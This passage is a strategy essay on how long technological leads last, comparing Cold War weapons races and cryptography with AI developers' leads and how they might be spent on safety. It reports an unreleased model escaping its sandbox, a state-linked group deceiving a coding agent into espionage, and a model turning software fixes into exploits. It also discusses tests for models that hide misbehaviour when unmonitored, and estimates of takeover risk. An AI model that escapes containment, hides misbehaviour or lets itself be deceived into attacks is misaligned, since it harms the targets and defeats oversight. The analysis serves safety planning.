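Open-weight AI models have trailed closed ones by roughly two to ten months, but researchers have only a few years of data on such lags. Earlier technologies provide a longer record. In each case below, one side had a technology that others wanted or were also looking for, and we know at least roughly when each side first succeeded.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lead | How the follower caught up |
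|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | Stolen designs and a large industrial effort |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 36 months | Mostly its own designs |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | A program already under way |
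| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 or February 1962 | 1 or 10 months | A program already under way |
| Deployed intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | A program already under way |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 60 months | Its own development |
| Public-key encryption | British intelligence, 1970–1974 | Academics, 1976–1978 | About 24 to 72 months | Independent discovery |
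| Differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Academics, 1988–1990 | About 170 to 190 months | Independent discovery |
| New commercial products, 1967–1986 | First seller | First competitors | 41 months on average | Their own versions |
| Porcelain | China, by about 600 | Europe, 1700s | Over 1,100 years | Eventual mastery of the craft |

The weapons and space entries start from a list in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) of six technologies that the rival superpowers considered strategically important. Bostrom puts the lags, very approximately, at 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months, and concludes that a few months to a few years is typical. The 60-month figure, for multiple-warhead missiles, is the least certain because the book dates both countries' missiles only by year, so the lag could be anything from just over four years to just under six.

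### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945 (National WWII Museum, *'Destroyer of Worlds'*), and the Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949 (Burr, 2009).

Spies shortened this lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed on details of the plutonium bomb before anyone had tested it. Burr, relying on the historian David Holloway, says intelligence saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so without it the lead might have been 61 to 73 months. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes goes further, saying the Soviets needed only a fraction of the cost, time and manpower because they could skip approaches that had failed for the Americans. The claim about time is hard to accept, because the Soviet program began in earnest in 1943 and took six years, about twice as long as the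 Manhattan Project.

The Soviet bomb took so long partly because a stolen design does not provide the materials. EBSCO's *Atomic Explosion in the USSR* calls the lack of uranium the greatest Soviet hurdle. The Soviet Union had to find ore in Eastern Europe and at home, and build secret cities to process it.

American intelligence analysts had expected the lead to last about eight years, but it lasted four. They thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and they repeated this estimate on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. Burr describes how they failed to consider relevant evidence that the CIA's own agents had collected, including details of metal production in the Soviet zone of Germany.

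The Soviet Union kept its first atomic test secret. The United States found out because a weather plane with special filters picked up radioactive dust five days later. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes. Training an AI model in secret leaves no comparable trace in the air, so a developer could lose its lead without noticing.

Other countries took longer, with Britain following in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, although Britain had formally taken part in the Manhattan Project (Shulman 2011). A similar gap between the first follower and the rest appears throughout Bostrom's list. The third country was about seven years behind the leader for the atomic bomb, five for the hydrogen bomb, eight for satellites and 42 for human spaceflight. No criminal group or individual has built a nuclear weapon in the eight decades since 1945. In AI,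 by contrast, a single open-weight release can let every class of adversary catch up at once.

### Which hydrogen bomb counts?

The length of the hydrogen bomb lead depends on which Soviet test ended it. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, compare three devices:

| Device | Date | Explosive power (tons of TNT) | Deliverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American "Mike" | November 1952 | More than 10 million | No, it weighed about 80 tons |
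| Soviet "Sloika" | August 12, 1953 | 400,000 | Yes |
| Soviet RDS-37 | November 22, 1955 | 1.6 million | Yes |

The American Mike and the Soviet RDS-37 had a two-stage design whose power designers could increase almost without limit. If only two-stage bombs count, the American lead was 36 months. Bostrom uses this lag, although the table in his book gives 1953 as the Soviet date. If any bomb that gets substantial energy from fusion counts, the lead was nine months. If the bomb has to fit in an aircraft, the Soviet Union was ahead in August 1953, because the United States had not yet tested a deliverable two-stage bomb.

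People in Washington had political reasons to prefer one definition. An early Soviet success would have supported critics who said the American program had started too slowly, so the critics' opponents had an interest in calling the Sloika just an improved atomic bomb. Wellerstein and Geist think American accounts have underrated the Sloika. Soviet designers valued it as a weapon, and it may have helped them reach the two-stage design.

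The right definition for a safety argument depends on the harm the argument is about. The Sloika was 20 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki, so anyone worried about losing a city should have used the nine-month figure.

Other entries are just as sensitive. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite on October 4, 1957 (Lehman, 2016, *“Sputnik-like” Events*), and the United States followed within four months. Bostrom's one-month lag for human spaceflight compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth with Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight, which did not reach orbit. The first American reached orbit ten months after Gagarin.

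For intercontinental missiles, who was ahead even depends on the definition. The Soviet Union flew one in August 1957, more than a year before the United States managed a full-range flight. But Bostrom counts deployed missiles, which puts the United States four months ahead. The United States also had far more of them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quotes a 1961 intelligence estimate that put the Soviet total at four, against about 40 American missiles. Until then, many American experts had believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor and had pushed for a crash program to close it. So within about a decade of overestimating its lead in atomic bombs, the United States failed to notice its lead in missiles.

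### Secret knowledge about codes

A private lead in finding jailbreaks would consist mainly of knowledge rather than physical facilities such as factories or launch sites, so the closest precedents come from cryptography.

Public-key encryption lets two people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, which they had to do before the 1970s. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote two papers in 1970 showing that such encryption might be possible. GCHQ's director later released them, according to The Aperiodical. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks described what was essentially the RSA system in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a close relative of the Diffie–Hellman method in 1974. Academics published Diffie–Hellman in 1976 and RSA in 1978, a year after announcing it.

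GCHQ was therefore ahead by about six years on the basic idea, four to five on RSA and two on Diffie–Hellman. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* divides the credit among the three men differently but gives the same dates. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie* adds that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did not know of the British work. GCHQ kept the secret for 27 years, until 1997, but its lead ended within six because outsiders discovered the idea independently.

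Differential cryptanalysis stayed private for longer. It attacks ciphers by encrypting many pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studying how that difference changes. The IBM team behind DES, the American cipher whose key length Lenstra and Verheul used as their benchmark, knew of the method by 1974, as Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept quiet about how it had designed DES, because explaining the design would have revealed the method and weakened an American advantage over other countries.

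Outsiders rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in steps. Some of the ideas appeared in an attack on another cipher in 1988, the year Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the method. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy described the method in a 1990 paper. Soon afterward, Biham and Shamir (1990) showed in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that they could break a version of DES with eight of its 16 rounds of scrambling in a few minutes on a personal computer. The private lead lasted 14 to 16 years.

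DES itself held up because IBM had used its lead to design the cipher against the attack. To break the full cipher, an attacker would have had to choose about 2⁴⁷ messages (more than 100 trillion) and get them all encrypted with the secret key, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. Defenders who find an attack before outsiders do, and before their design is final, can thus build a system that survives the attack's publication.

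Coppersmith helped to design DES, so this is partly an insider's account of his own team. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Biham and Shamir, repeats his disclosure but adds no independent evidence. The dates also show only when the public caught up. If another country's intelligence service found the method in 1980 and said nothing, the lead over that service was six years. A developer with a private collection of jailbreaks likewise can't tell from public disclosures whether an adversary has already found the same ones.

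This lead lasted several times as long as GCHQ's, perhaps because few people outside governments and large companies were trying to break ciphers in the 1970s. Many more people probe AI safeguards, so 14 years is a poor guide to how long a jailbreak can stay private.

### Competition between companies

Companies leak information much faster than these agencies did. Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop something. Within about a year, they knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

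An imitator who knows how a product works still has to design, test and manufacture its own version, so copying is only modestly cheaper and faster than original development. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) compared the two for 48 new products and found that, on average, imitators spent about 65% as much money as the innovator and took about 70% as long.

These findings are reasonably consistent. Suppose a product took three years to develop and its details leak a year after launch. An imitator who needs 70% of the original development time will take another 2.1 years, giving the innovator a lead of 3.1 years. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major innovations and found that, for those from 1967 to 1986, later competitors arrived an average of 3.4 years after launch.

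At the start of the twentieth century, the average had been almost 33 years, so it halved about every 24 years. If it had kept falling at that rate after the study ended, it would now be around ten months, close to the longest lags for open-weight models. This extrapolates 40 years from data on 46 products, so it shows only that AI's short lags would fit the earlier trend. Agarwal and Gort also measured when competitors entered the market, and a competitor's first product may be worse than the leader's.

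Ideas spread faster when they are published. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas take to spread between American companies, and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The difference suggests that an AI company can lengthen its lead somewhat by publishing less, although its competitors will still learn from its products and from employees who leave.

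### Technologies that resist copying

Some technologies have resisted copying in recent decades. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighter jets, despite far better access to information. They contrast this with the usual view in international relations that a rising country has an "advantage of backwardness" because it can use research that others have paid for.

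The difficulty comes from the number of small problems. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines. A fighter jet's software has millions of lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 defects, any of which might ruin a mission or make the aircraft unreliable. Even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft, according to The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). A spy can steal an engine's drawings, but much of what its makers know is tacit skill, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down.

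By contrast, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing and to foreign technology obtained through trade and espionage. The two positions are compatible if copying helps a country build good weapons but not the very best. The testimony is the more relevant warning if an outside adversary needs only a good enough weapon.

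Another long monopoly is ASML's in machines for printing the most advanced computer chips. The Dutch company shipped an early version of its extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2010, and by 2025 no other company had sold one. Buyers can examine the machine, but to copy it a rival would also need the specialized suppliers that make its mirrors and lasers, and engineers who know how to make the parts work together.

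A follower can also fall too far behind to learn from the leader. Bostrom compares technological competition to a bicycle race, in which riders save effort by staying close behind someone else but lose this advantage if they drop too far back. Similarly, a country that cannot make ordinary jet engines gains little from the plans for an advanced one.

### Where AI fits

The cases suggest several reasons why a lead lasts or ends, and these reasons apply very differently to a model's weights, the know-how for training it, and the chips it runs on.

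| Factor | Weights | Training know-how | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill (lengthens a lead) | Little, if the goal is only to run a copy | A good deal | A great deal |
| Large supply chain (lengthens it) | None beyond rented servers | Access to much computing power | One of the most complex in any industry |
| Secrecy that survives use (lengthens it) | Good for the weights, but answers allow distillation | Good, though results hint at the methods | Fairly good: a finished chip reveals its design, not how to manufacture it |
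| Proof that the thing is possible (shortens it) | Each release sets a target for rivals | Encourages rivals to search for the method | Helps little without factories |
| Espionage (shortens it) | One theft can end the lead | Saves time, as it did for the Soviet bomb | Saves some time |
| Mobile staff (shortens it) | Matters mainly if someone takes a copy | Probably the main leak | Helps, but a rival needs whole teams |
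| Copyable files (shortens it) | The whole model is a file | Code and notes are; experience is not | Only the designs are |

Model weights most resemble EternalBlue, the attack tool the NSA lost, because a thief can use a copy immediately. The Soviet bomb is a misleading precedent for stolen weights because Soviet engineers spent four years turning stolen knowledge into a weapon.

Training know-how is closer to the industrial secrets that Mansfield studied. Competitors see a new model's abilities on the day it is released. They also hire some of the people who worked on it and try to reproduce the results. They may also find the same methods on their own, as academics did with public-key encryption.

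Making chips is like making jet engines, and it is the part of AI where a lead of many years is most plausible. But outsiders can buy or rent the chips they need to attack an AI system, so a manufacturing monopoly supports a safety argument only if it keeps computing power away from them. Such a monopoly hinders a state that wants to train frontier models much more than it hinders a criminal group that wants to run a downloaded one.

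A thief who copies a developer's model weights catches up that day, but starts to fall behind again when the developer finishes its next model, unless the thief also has the know-how and chips to keep up.

### How much can a few famous races show?

Bostrom's six lags have a median of 20 months. If they were a random sample, the true median for technologies of this kind would lie between the shortest and longest lags, 1 and 60 months, with about 97% confidence. That range is too wide to help a developer choose between a four-month and a forty-month plan. The median is also sensitive to individual lags. Using nine months instead of 36 for the hydrogen bomb lowers it to six and a half months.

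The six cases are also not a random sample. All of them involve the same two countries, at a time when both were spending heavily to match each other. The Soviet Union used versions of one rocket for its first intercontinental missile, its first satellite and Gagarin's flight, so half of the cases share an origin. A follower that was already building its own rocket could respond within weeks, but that is little evidence of how quickly a follower could respond if it started only after the leader had succeeded.

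Both superpowers also eventually acquired every technology on the list. Leaving out races that the follower never finished makes leads look shorter than they were. The United States landed people on the moon in 1969 and no other country has done so since, a lead of 57 years so far. The list also omits secret leads that have not yet ended. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* recounts that when Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that IBM had found no stronger attack on DES, Coppersmith stayed silent.

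Another selection bias works in the opposite direction, because people remember races with a clear winner and forget technologies that spread quickly without one. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but it did not change the balance of power, and every developed country now has it. If AI is more like electricity than the atomic bomb, a list of weapons programs is the wrong comparison. Nobody can say how far these biases cancel out, because there is no complete list of technologies to sample from.

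The length of a lead also depends on the number of competitors. Bostrom notes that if projects' finishing times follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between first and second place shrinks slowly as the number of projects grows. With a standard deviation of 12 months, the expected gap is about 13.5 months for two projects, eight months for five and just over six months for ten. Frontier AI has several serious competitors, while the Cold War races had two, so leads in AI should be shorter for this reason alone.

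The cases suggest that a lead over a determined and well-funded rival lasts about one month to five years, while leads last two to 16 years for some secret methods and decades for products that need rare industrial skills. The lags of open-weight models are near the short end of the first range. They are shorter than the average lead in Agarwal and Gort's data, but about what one would expect in a field with short development cycles. If the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are a typical development time, a follower that began work on release day and needed 70% as long would finish in about six months.

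The leading AI companies are closer to each other than almost any of the historical rivals were. Anthropic and OpenAI are tied on Epoch's index, a smaller gap than even the one-month lag in human spaceflight. AI also spreads unusually far. A lone novice lags the leaders by several months to a year, whereas no individual has ever obtained any of the weapons on Bostrom's list.

The assistant from the first section requires a lead of about four months, and only three of Bostrom's six lags are clearly longer than that. The secret that had to last three years requires a lead of 40 months, which includes four months for better protection. Only the lags for the atomic bomb and the multiple-warhead missile were that long, and the United States would have kept its atomic lead even longer if it had caught Fuchs.

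## Can a developer keep a lead and spend it on safety?

A developer that is well ahead can stop to check its work, while one in a tied race would fall behind if it stopped. This is a common argument for trying to lead in AI. A company with a six-month lead can spend some of that time testing a new model, retraining it or improving security. But the lead also protects the developer's systems from outsiders, and time spent on safety work reduces that protection.

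### A budget of six months

Suppose the company from the first section has AI that is six months ahead of anything outsiders can use. It uses this AI to look for weaknesses in its assistant, and it needs up to four months to find and repair one. It also wants to delay its next model to check it for misalignment. If outsiders don't slow down, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, so the company can delay for at most two months and still have the four it may need for a repair.

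Because the lead is uncertain, even those two months are risky to spend. The figures below use the same lognormal distribution as before, with a spread of 0.5, and take one month off the median lead for each month of delay:

| Delay | Median lead left | Risk with a 4-month repair | Risk with a 2-month repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 21% | 1.4% |
| 1 month | 5 months | 33% | 3.3% |
| 2 months | 4 months | 50% | 8.3% |
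| 3 months | 3 months | 72% | 21% |

After a two-month delay, outsiders have an even chance of catching up before the company finishes a repair, even though subtracting the delay from its lead appears to leave just enough time.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how the company uses it. If one month is enough to set up monthly testing, the repair time falls to two months and the risk from outsiders drops from 21% to 3.3%. If the company spends the month looking for misalignment, it may reduce a more serious danger, but the risk from outsiders rises to 33%. A delay also shortens the lead by less if followers depend on the leader. If they slow to half their usual pace when they have nothing new to copy, a three-month delay takes only a month and a half off the lead.

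Both leading American companies have recently traded some of their lead for safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the shift would have a cost but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

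Anthropic then postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and model-weight security, and that it was moving more than 100 technical employees off capability work. The delay was not a response to a particular incident.

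Six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's lead over the best open-weight model in early December, which was 93 days on Raschka's measure. It is less than a quarter of the six to seven months by which open-weight models trailed in hacking. Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI, so it had no lead over OpenAI to use for safety work.

### Plans for different amounts of time

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sorts strategies for dealing with misaligned AI by how much time they allow and how much political support they need. The plans in Greenblatt (2025), *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, run from international cooperation to almost no support at all:

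| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, by securing a national lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company that is willing to use its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody; a small team inside a company works with limited computing power | Very little |

Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. These are personal estimates, and the plans differ in more than time, since a government that could enforce Plan A could also enforce many other measures.

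Plan C is the one a developer can carry out alone. The company has to divide its lead between training more capable models, evaluating them and using them for urgent work, such as safety research or defense against a reckless rival. Evaluation can take a lot of time. Staff might set traps to see whether a model misbehaves when there are no signs of monitoring, or retrain a misbehaving model and check whether it has stopped or has only learned to hide the behavior.

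The case for spending the lead this way is that a weaker model the company has checked well may be more useful than a stronger one it cannot trust. The stronger model would do the urgent work faster, but it might be better at fooling its evaluators, and training it would leave less time to check for this. However, if the company spends so long on evaluation that its current model can no longer finish the work before a rival catches up, it has to train a stronger one, which uses up still more of the lead.

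Plan C's range of two to nine months describes the whole lead. If the company must keep four months to protect its systems from outsiders, it can spend at most five on safety, and none at the lower end of the range.

Nobody knows how much an extra month of lead improves safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show the problems that matter now. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research. That is as long as a Plan B lead and longer than any Plan C lead, so on Amodei's figures a company acting alone cannot get the time it needs.

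### What keeps a lead from shrinking?

A developer or its government can try to make up for the months it spends on safety by slowing everyone else down, mainly through chip export controls, better security, secrecy about methods, and limits on who may use the models.

**Chip export controls** slow rivals trying to train frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In a policy paper on competition with China up to 2028, Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead in computing power to their innovation and the export controls that protect it.

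The effect depends on how much computing power the controls take away. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a rival with the same methods but half the computing power can train an equally good model about 4.6 months later. With a quarter, the delay is about nine months, and with a tenth, about 15. These figures probably overstate the delay. Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of GPT-5's computation, for which the same formula gives 16 months, but Moonshot came close to GPT-5 in less than six.

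Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls restrict, so it is not a disinterested source. The lag of Chinese models is consistent with its view, but those companies could be behind for other reasons.

**Better security** prevents a sudden loss of the lead through theft, although it does not slow a rival's own research. Suppose a company with a six-month lead has a 25% chance of losing all of it to a thief. On average, it would keep four and a half months. If a six-week delay to improve security removed that risk, the company would keep four and a half months for certain. The delay is better for a safety argument, even though the average is the same, because the argument fails completely if the lead falls to zero.

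Secrecy slows the spread of training methods. Mansfield found that rivals took about a year to learn in detail how a new product worked. Open-weight developers have usually matched closed models in less time, so they must either learn closed developers' secrets faster or find similar methods themselves. Either way, a company should not expect secrecy to protect its lead for a full year.

**Limits on access from abroad** make it harder for foreign rivals to distill a model and for foreign attackers to misuse it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses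 and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

The restriction therefore took tools away from defenders as well as attackers. It also didn't cover models from other countries, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the following month. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without frontier developers to keep open-weight models in reserve in case this happens again. If many do, restrictions meant to protect the American lead will increase demand for the models that are eroding it.

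No one knows how much restricting access delays a determined attacker. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent for espionage against about 30 organizations, after persuading it that the work was defensive testing. Attackers who deceive a model may also lie about their nationality to get access.

### When a rival releases first

If the lead runs out anyway, a developer may face pressure to weaken its safeguards, because customers can get a similar product elsewhere with fewer restrictions. Some companies have written this possibility into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which protections a model needs before they train or release it.

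OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had really changed, and it had to announce the adjustment publicly. It also had to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic said in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its required safeguards in a similar case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It said it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

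The third version of Anthropic's policy relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's basic principle is flexibility and that Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. He thinks the most important commitments are regular risk reports, a safety roadmap, and the need for approval from senior executives, the board and the trust that helps to oversee the company. Because Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, it has less need for a special clause about rivals.

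These clauses use the same reasoning as the uplift model, that a second unprotected system adds little to the expected damage once a rival's is available. The expected damage has still risen, so it matters that both companies promised to say so publicly.

The reasoning also fails if the rival's system is comparable only in general ability. Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests. A company that removed its hacking safeguards because of Kimi K3's general scores would have given attackers help they could not yet get elsewhere. Before invoking such a clause, a developer should therefore test the rival's model on the specific ability that its own safeguards cover.

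### Does trying to lead start a race?

A lead is worth less if the effort to gain it makes everyone else speed up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits to "a real tension" because this works best if Anthropic leads, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. Since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz thinks the benefit of leading does not justify the acceleration.

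The same dispute exists between countries. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI with general human abilities. In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz warns that such a program, though meant to win a race with China, could start one. As of early 2025, the Chinese government seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in world dominance. In a race, both countries might neglect safety, and either might attack if it expected to lose.

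Supporters of racing usually answer that China would race whatever the United States did. Chinese companies have competed hard, but that is weak evidence of the government's intentions, because companies also compete for money. Mateusz adds that winning the race might not be decisive. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted.

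A rival that cannot catch up might instead sabotage the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will do this to stop one another from developing superintelligence alone, and that the threat of sabotage will deter them all from trying. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

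| Claim | Delaney's probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through cyberattacks, sabotage or worse | 60% | China may fear retaliation, or prefer to copy or steal American models |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | American leaders may think China is bluffing, or move their projects underground |

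Each probability assumes the claims above it are true, so the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Lowering every estimate by ten points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%. Deterrence is harder without a clear line that a project must not cross. However, Delaney points out that ambiguous threats can also deter, and that a country can begin with small attacks to show its limits.

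For the company with a six-month lead, a successful attack of this size would use up the entire lead. Whether its lead provokes such an attack probably depends on how fast AI is improving. In Delaney's account, the gap in capability threatens China, and a few months' lead is a small gap when AI is improving at an ordinary pace. If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the same few months might be enough to dominate a rival. A developer would then face the greatest danger of sabotage when it most needs time for safety work.

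Deterrence also conflicts with keeping the lead secure. Delaney notes that its supporters might want developers to stop short of the highest security level, so that rivals can see the work and have options less drastic than missiles. But a project that a rival can inspect and sabotage is also easier to steal from.

### Will the leader spend the time on safety, and who can check?

Even if nobody attacks or overtakes the leader, it may use its lead to earn money or get further ahead. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies sometimes use it for safety instead, but both chose how long to wait. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A skeptic could take the shorter wait as a sign that Anthropic will not make a serious sacrifice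 voluntarily. One would also expect it from a company that thinks a longer wait is right but has little lead to give up while its rivals do not wait.

Outsiders have trouble judging such choices because the secrecy that protects a lead also hides how the company uses it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which depended on redacted evidence.

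This is better than no outside check, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations. Companies can reduce the problem by publishing figures that reveal little about their methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of a company's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The figures on computing power would give outsiders some idea of whether a company that says it is spending its lead on safety is doing so.

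### Slowing down by agreement

If all the leading developers slow down together, none of them has to give up its position to gain time for safety. Such an agreement depends on verification rather than on a lead, because each developer needs to know that the others are keeping their promises.

Amodei proposes first placing evaluators inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have at banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier AI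 development.

The members of an agreement also need to choose what to limit. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect post-training, so GLM-5.3 would count as no advance over GLM-5.2, because all of its improvement came from post-training.

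Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would have an incentive to relabel this work as safety research, so *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) recommends counting doubtful cases as capability work. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave less computing power for safety. In October, The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that Altman had taken employees through three proposals under discussion in the industry. The Information expected agreement among all frontier developers to be hard to reach.

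An agreement with China is even harder, but not obviously impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an American president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. The group thinks this is plausible because Chinese leaders have similar worries about losing control and disrupting society. Delaney argues that both countries would benefit from good verification, because without it each has a reason to break the agreement first.

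Verification covers only the members, so an agreement still relies on assumptions about outsiders. Suppose the members work at half speed while outsiders who are six months behind continue at full speed. The lead falls below four months after four months and disappears after a year, by which time the members have gained only six extra months. For the members to gain a year, the agreement has to include or hold back everyone who is less than a year behind, or less than 16 months behind if the members want to keep a four-month lead. Based on the lags measured in 2025 and 2026, that group includes nearly all the leading open-weight developers, several of which are Chinese.

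Amodei proposes keeping the export controls during negotiations so that Chinese developers cannot use a slowdown to take the lead. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also supports the three chip bills that Amodei backs. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks of this size. It wants the United Nations to start work on verification before the next major leap in capability, drawing on arms control between countries that distrusted each other.

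Even under a worldwide agreement, criminals and other small groups could keep improving the open-weight models they had already downloaded, and evaluators inside the frontier companies would not see this work.

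## Can defenders manage with a shorter lead?

No agreement between AI companies can stop criminals from improving models they already have, so defenders may have to accept that a dangerous capability will spread. They can still reduce the lead they need before then by getting new capabilities before anyone else, removing whole classes of flaws from software, and preparing society for attacks that succeed.

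### Giving defenders first access

Anthropic tried the first approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later turned Firefox and Windows fixes into working attacks. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that let selected organizations, but not the public, use the model to find flaws in their own software and in open-source code. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

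In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it moved the existing members into a wider program with three levels of access, and security professionals can apply.

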